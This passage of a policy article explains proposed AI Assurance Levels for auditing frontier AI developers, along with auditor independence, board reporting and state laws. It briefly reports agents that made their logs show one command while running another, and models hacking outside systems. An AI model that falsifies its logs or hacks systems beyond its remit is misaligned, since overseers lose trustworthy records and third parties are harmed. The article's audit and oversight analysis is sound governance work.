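Not every audit can be equally thorough, so the paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how far others can rely on an auditor's conclusion. They are different from the access levels AL1 to AL3 in the debate over the European code, which describe what an evaluator receives.

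| Level | Length | Rough cost | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with prompt investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with prompt investment |

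To see how the levels differ, suppose a company claims that its software monitors every AI agent its staff use.

At AAL-1, auditors test several versions of one system, with its filters on and off. They read a limited set of internal documents and interview a few key people. They can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, and obvious gaps between a policy and its supporting documents. But they have to take the company's word that the monitor runs on every agent. Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first audits at this level.

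At AAL-2, the auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat some of the company's own tests, interview staff in several departments, read records of past incidents and check that the model they examined is the one in use. To test the monitoring claim, they could pick agents' runs at random and look for the monitor's record of each. This would expose carelessness, but the auditors still assume that their sample is representative and that nobody is deceiving them. If the monitor skipped 2% of runs and the auditors checked 50, they would have about a 36% chance of finding no skipped runs.

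At AAL-3, a lead auditor stays for years and may examine any system, process or decision. The auditors see major training runs, releases and exceptions to safety rules as they happen. They also account for the company's computing power, so a large undisclosed training run would show up as missing capacity. Software could continuously match every agent against the monitor's records, so the auditors wouldn't need to sample them. A company could still fool the auditors by compromising the monitoring equipment or by colluding with others.

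AAL-4 auditors assume that the company has ample resources and is trying hard to cheat. They accept a log only if hardware and cryptography show that nobody has altered it. Several teams work separately, inspect buildings without warning and take sample chips apart to look for tampering. Employees can earn bounties for revealing hidden computers. The paper calls this level "treaty-grade" because governments might one day need it to verify an agreement between the United States and China on basic AI safety standards.

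The levels are mostly about whether the company makes mistakes or lies, but its models can also mislead an auditor. In the summer of 2026, some of OpenAI's agents made their logs show one command while they ran another. An AAL-2 auditor who trusted an honest company's logs could have missed this, so some of the tamper protection the paper reserves for AAL-4 may be worth having much earlier.

The paper recommends AAL-1 now as the minimum for all frontier AI, which it defines as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. It recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, which might be defined as those that, within the past year, had produced a system less than three months behind the best one at the time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would clearly qualify by that measure.

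Audits don't always fit one level. METR's assessment of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 took months and drew on interviews and confidential records, as an AAL-2 audit would. But METR did not test the unreleased models, although even an AAL-1 audit would normally include such tests. Auditors could avoid misleading readers by stating one level for their work on the models and another for their work on the organisation.

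A conclusion at any level can also go out of date within days. The paper therefore proposes that each certificate specify the version, settings and safeguards it covers, and that it lapse or drop to a lower level when one of these changes materially.

### Independence, payment and readers

The paper's rules would bar a lead auditor from directly holding shares in the company under audit. Other team members could hold such shares if they disclosed them, because so many AI experts own them that a complete ban could leave too few auditors. Audit firms would have to keep auditing separate from consulting. People moving between an auditor and an AI company would first have to wait out a cooling-off period, though a recent employee of the company under audit could still help as a subcontractor on a narrow technical question.

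An audit firm should also not depend heavily on any single client. Other fields often limit each client to 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees. A firm whose only clients were the six signers, each paying the same, would earn about 17% of its fees from each, more than either limit allows. Brundage and colleagues suggest that frontier AI may need a higher limit because there are so few companies to audit. That is realistic, but it would permit more of the dependence the limit is meant to prevent. A firm could instead take on clients elsewhere in the AI industry.

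The paper calls for progress by the end of 2026 towards ways of paying auditors that don't make them financially dependent on the companies they audit. At AAL-3, someone other than the company must pay. The accord's signers also have to hire their auditors by the end of 2026, but the accord has no rule on payment, so most will probably pay them directly, as the plants in Gujarat did before the experiment.

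If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference and treat the refusal as a sign that the missing evidence would have been unfavourable. Financial auditors can formally qualify or withhold their opinion when a client limits what they can examine. Adverse inferences would give AI auditors some leverage even without legal powers, provided the company cannot stop them from publishing.

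The paper also sets out who should read the report. The board and relevant executives would get the full report, as would regulators in some cases. Other employees and relevant public bodies could get a lightly redacted version. The public would get a standard summary of the scope, assurance level and conclusions, with the auditor's statement that the summary is fair. An arbitrator would settle disputes about redactions. In METR's November 2026 documents on Anthropic, by contrast, the company could remove any non-public information it chose.

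### An overseer for the auditors

In 2001 the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had failed to expose. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to set standards for the auditors of listed companies, inspect their work and punish serious failures.

Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI. It would be a non-profit, so that it could compete for experts by paying more than the government does. The government would give final approval to its standards. The body would accredit auditors and inspect their audits, and could fine them or withdraw their accreditation. It could also have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, much like the back-checks in Gujarat.

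AI companies and auditors would both have reason to try to influence such a body, so the paper recommends that a significant share of its board come from outside the two industries. It also suggests using a mix of funding sources and letting several governments appoint and remove board members so that no single government can control the body.

This would require legislation. The paper recommends that, until then, companies, investors, insurers and philanthropists pay for independent watchdogs. The watchdogs could publish how much auditing capacity exists and test whether different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence.

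Financial auditing is an encouraging but limited precedent. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that conflicts of interest have persisted since the reforms, as has a focus on procedure that can miss wider problems. An AI overseer might also be reluctant to use its strongest penalty, withdrawing an auditor's accreditation. If only three firms in the world can audit a company's biological safeguards, losing one would harm everyone who relies on those audits.

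### How a finding would reach the board

The accord's internal team resembles the internal audit teams at large companies in other industries, whose members check their colleagues' work. The head of internal audit usually reports to a board committee as well as to management, and the committee has a say in the head's pay and dismissal. Otherwise the executives whose work the team criticises could cut its budget or replace its head.

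Suppose an internal team finds that its company's monitor skips agents that run overnight. The team records the evidence, rates the severity and tells the engineers responsible for the monitor. One engineer takes charge of the fix, which is due in 30 days. If the fix arrives on time, the team checks a new sample of overnight runs before closing the case. If the fix is late, or if an executive accepts the risk, the team takes the case to the board committee along with the executive's reasons.

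The outside auditor arrives in May, reads the list of open and closed cases, re-tests a few closed ones and looks for gaps the team has missed. The committee then has three accounts of the monitor, from the engineers, the internal team and the outside auditor. If the engineers report full coverage but the auditor has found gaps, the directors know where to start asking questions, even if they couldn't have judged the software themselves.

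Giving safety warnings a way to reach the board without going through executives could matter a great deal. On the day Trump and the companies signed the accord, Basu notes, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI had set up a board committee on safety in 2024, so having a committee is not enough. The warnings have to reach the directors, who must understand them and be willing to overrule management. Overruling management will be harder at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace directors.

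In *What boards need to know about the White House Accord*, Duggan (2026) recommends more active oversight by boards. Duggan is a risk-consulting partner at EY, a large accounting firm that sells this kind of advice.

The committee could also choose the outside auditor. Sarbanes-Oxley requires the board's audit committee at a listed American company to appoint and oversee the financial auditor, so that managers don't pick the firm that checks their accounts. At AI companies, managers will probably make the choice, at least at first, because the companies have to hire an auditor by December 31 and the committee doesn't have to meet until a month later.

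Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit teams too close to the company to provide credible assurance on their own, although companies sometimes describe these teams as independent because they work separately from the product teams. The accord's design is sound in this respect because it calls for both an internal team and an outside auditor.

### What state laws require

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. The framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When the company releases a new frontier model, it must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. A company that used none could probably comply by saying so. An earlier draft would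 have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed this before passing the bill.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach and gives companies 72 hours to report serious incidents. It doesn't require an outside audit either.

According to Brundage and colleagues, both laws fully cover information security but only partly cover deliberate misuse of AI systems and unintended behaviour by them. Neither covers social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. They also point out that existing regulations contain few substantive standards and mostly require companies to have some kind of safety policy. An auditor could therefore correctly report that a company had fully complied with a weak policy.

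California's law may still give the accord some force. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million when a large developer fails to follow its own published framework. If a signer wrote its promise of an independent auditor into that framework, breaking the promise could violate state law. A company could avoid this by leaving the promise out, so whether its framework includes the promise may be a sign of how seriously it takes the accord. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi (2026) argues that how California implements its law will matter elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

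California's Senate Bill 813, introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to verify AI safety, and would have given the developers they certified some protection in lawsuits. That could be a strong incentive to seek certification, since one large lawsuit might cost far more than many audits. But if developers can choose among several designated bodies, the most lenient one may attract the most business. Brundage and colleagues warn that a broad liability shield in return for shallow audits by unqualified auditors would leave almost everyone worse off.

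The preferred starting point in the proposal for graded audits is government purchasing. A health or defence agency could refuse to buy an AI service unless an accredited auditor had examined the developer at a specified assurance level. An agency could do this without imposing audits on the whole industry, and a company that failed to comply would lose sales. This requirement would not affect developers that don't sell to governments.

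### Cost, scarce expertise and false reassurance

The fees are trivial for the largest developers. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding when the accord was signed, enough to pay for 30,000 AAL-2 audits at the paper's starting estimate. But the estimates may be too low. METR's six-day investigation at OpenAI used about $400,000 worth of free access to models, already within the range the paper gives for a whole AAL-1 audit.

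The staff time, delayed releases and risk of leaks that come with an audit may burden a company more than the fee. All of these, including the fee, would be harder on a smaller developer. If audits remain voluntary, careless companies will save money and release sooner than the careful companies that pay for them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want wide participation, with deeper audits only where the risks justify them.

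The shortage of experts is harder to fix with money, at least quickly. Few people understand both frontier models and biological weapons, and many of them work for the AI companies or own shares in them. The paper proposes that large professional firms team up with small specialist groups, with one lead auditor responsible for the whole result. It also suggests training academic researchers, who have many of the necessary skills and could use the extra income. Both ideas are sensible, but neither will produce many new auditors by December 31. The partnerships could also lead a well-known firm to sign a report it barely understands while a subcontractor does the real work.

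Small auditors may also refuse to audit the most dangerous systems, because a single lawsuit over a bad audit could bankrupt them. The paper supports limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, as long as either the auditor or the developer remains liable for harm.

The most serious of these objections is that audits could give false reassurance. Accountants have long complained of an "expectations gap", in which the public believes that an audit rules out fraud although auditors promise much less. AI companies could widen the gap by advertising that they have passed an audit. Fixed checklists would make the problem worse, since companies would learn to satisfy them without becoming safer.

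The assurance levels are meant to deal with this by making auditors state what they did not rule out. An AAL-1 report would have to make clear that the auditors largely took the company at its word. That should help insurers and large customers who read the report, but other people may see only the word "audited". Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that work at AAL-1 would not qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields. It would be safer to call such work a review and keep "audit" for AAL-2 and above.
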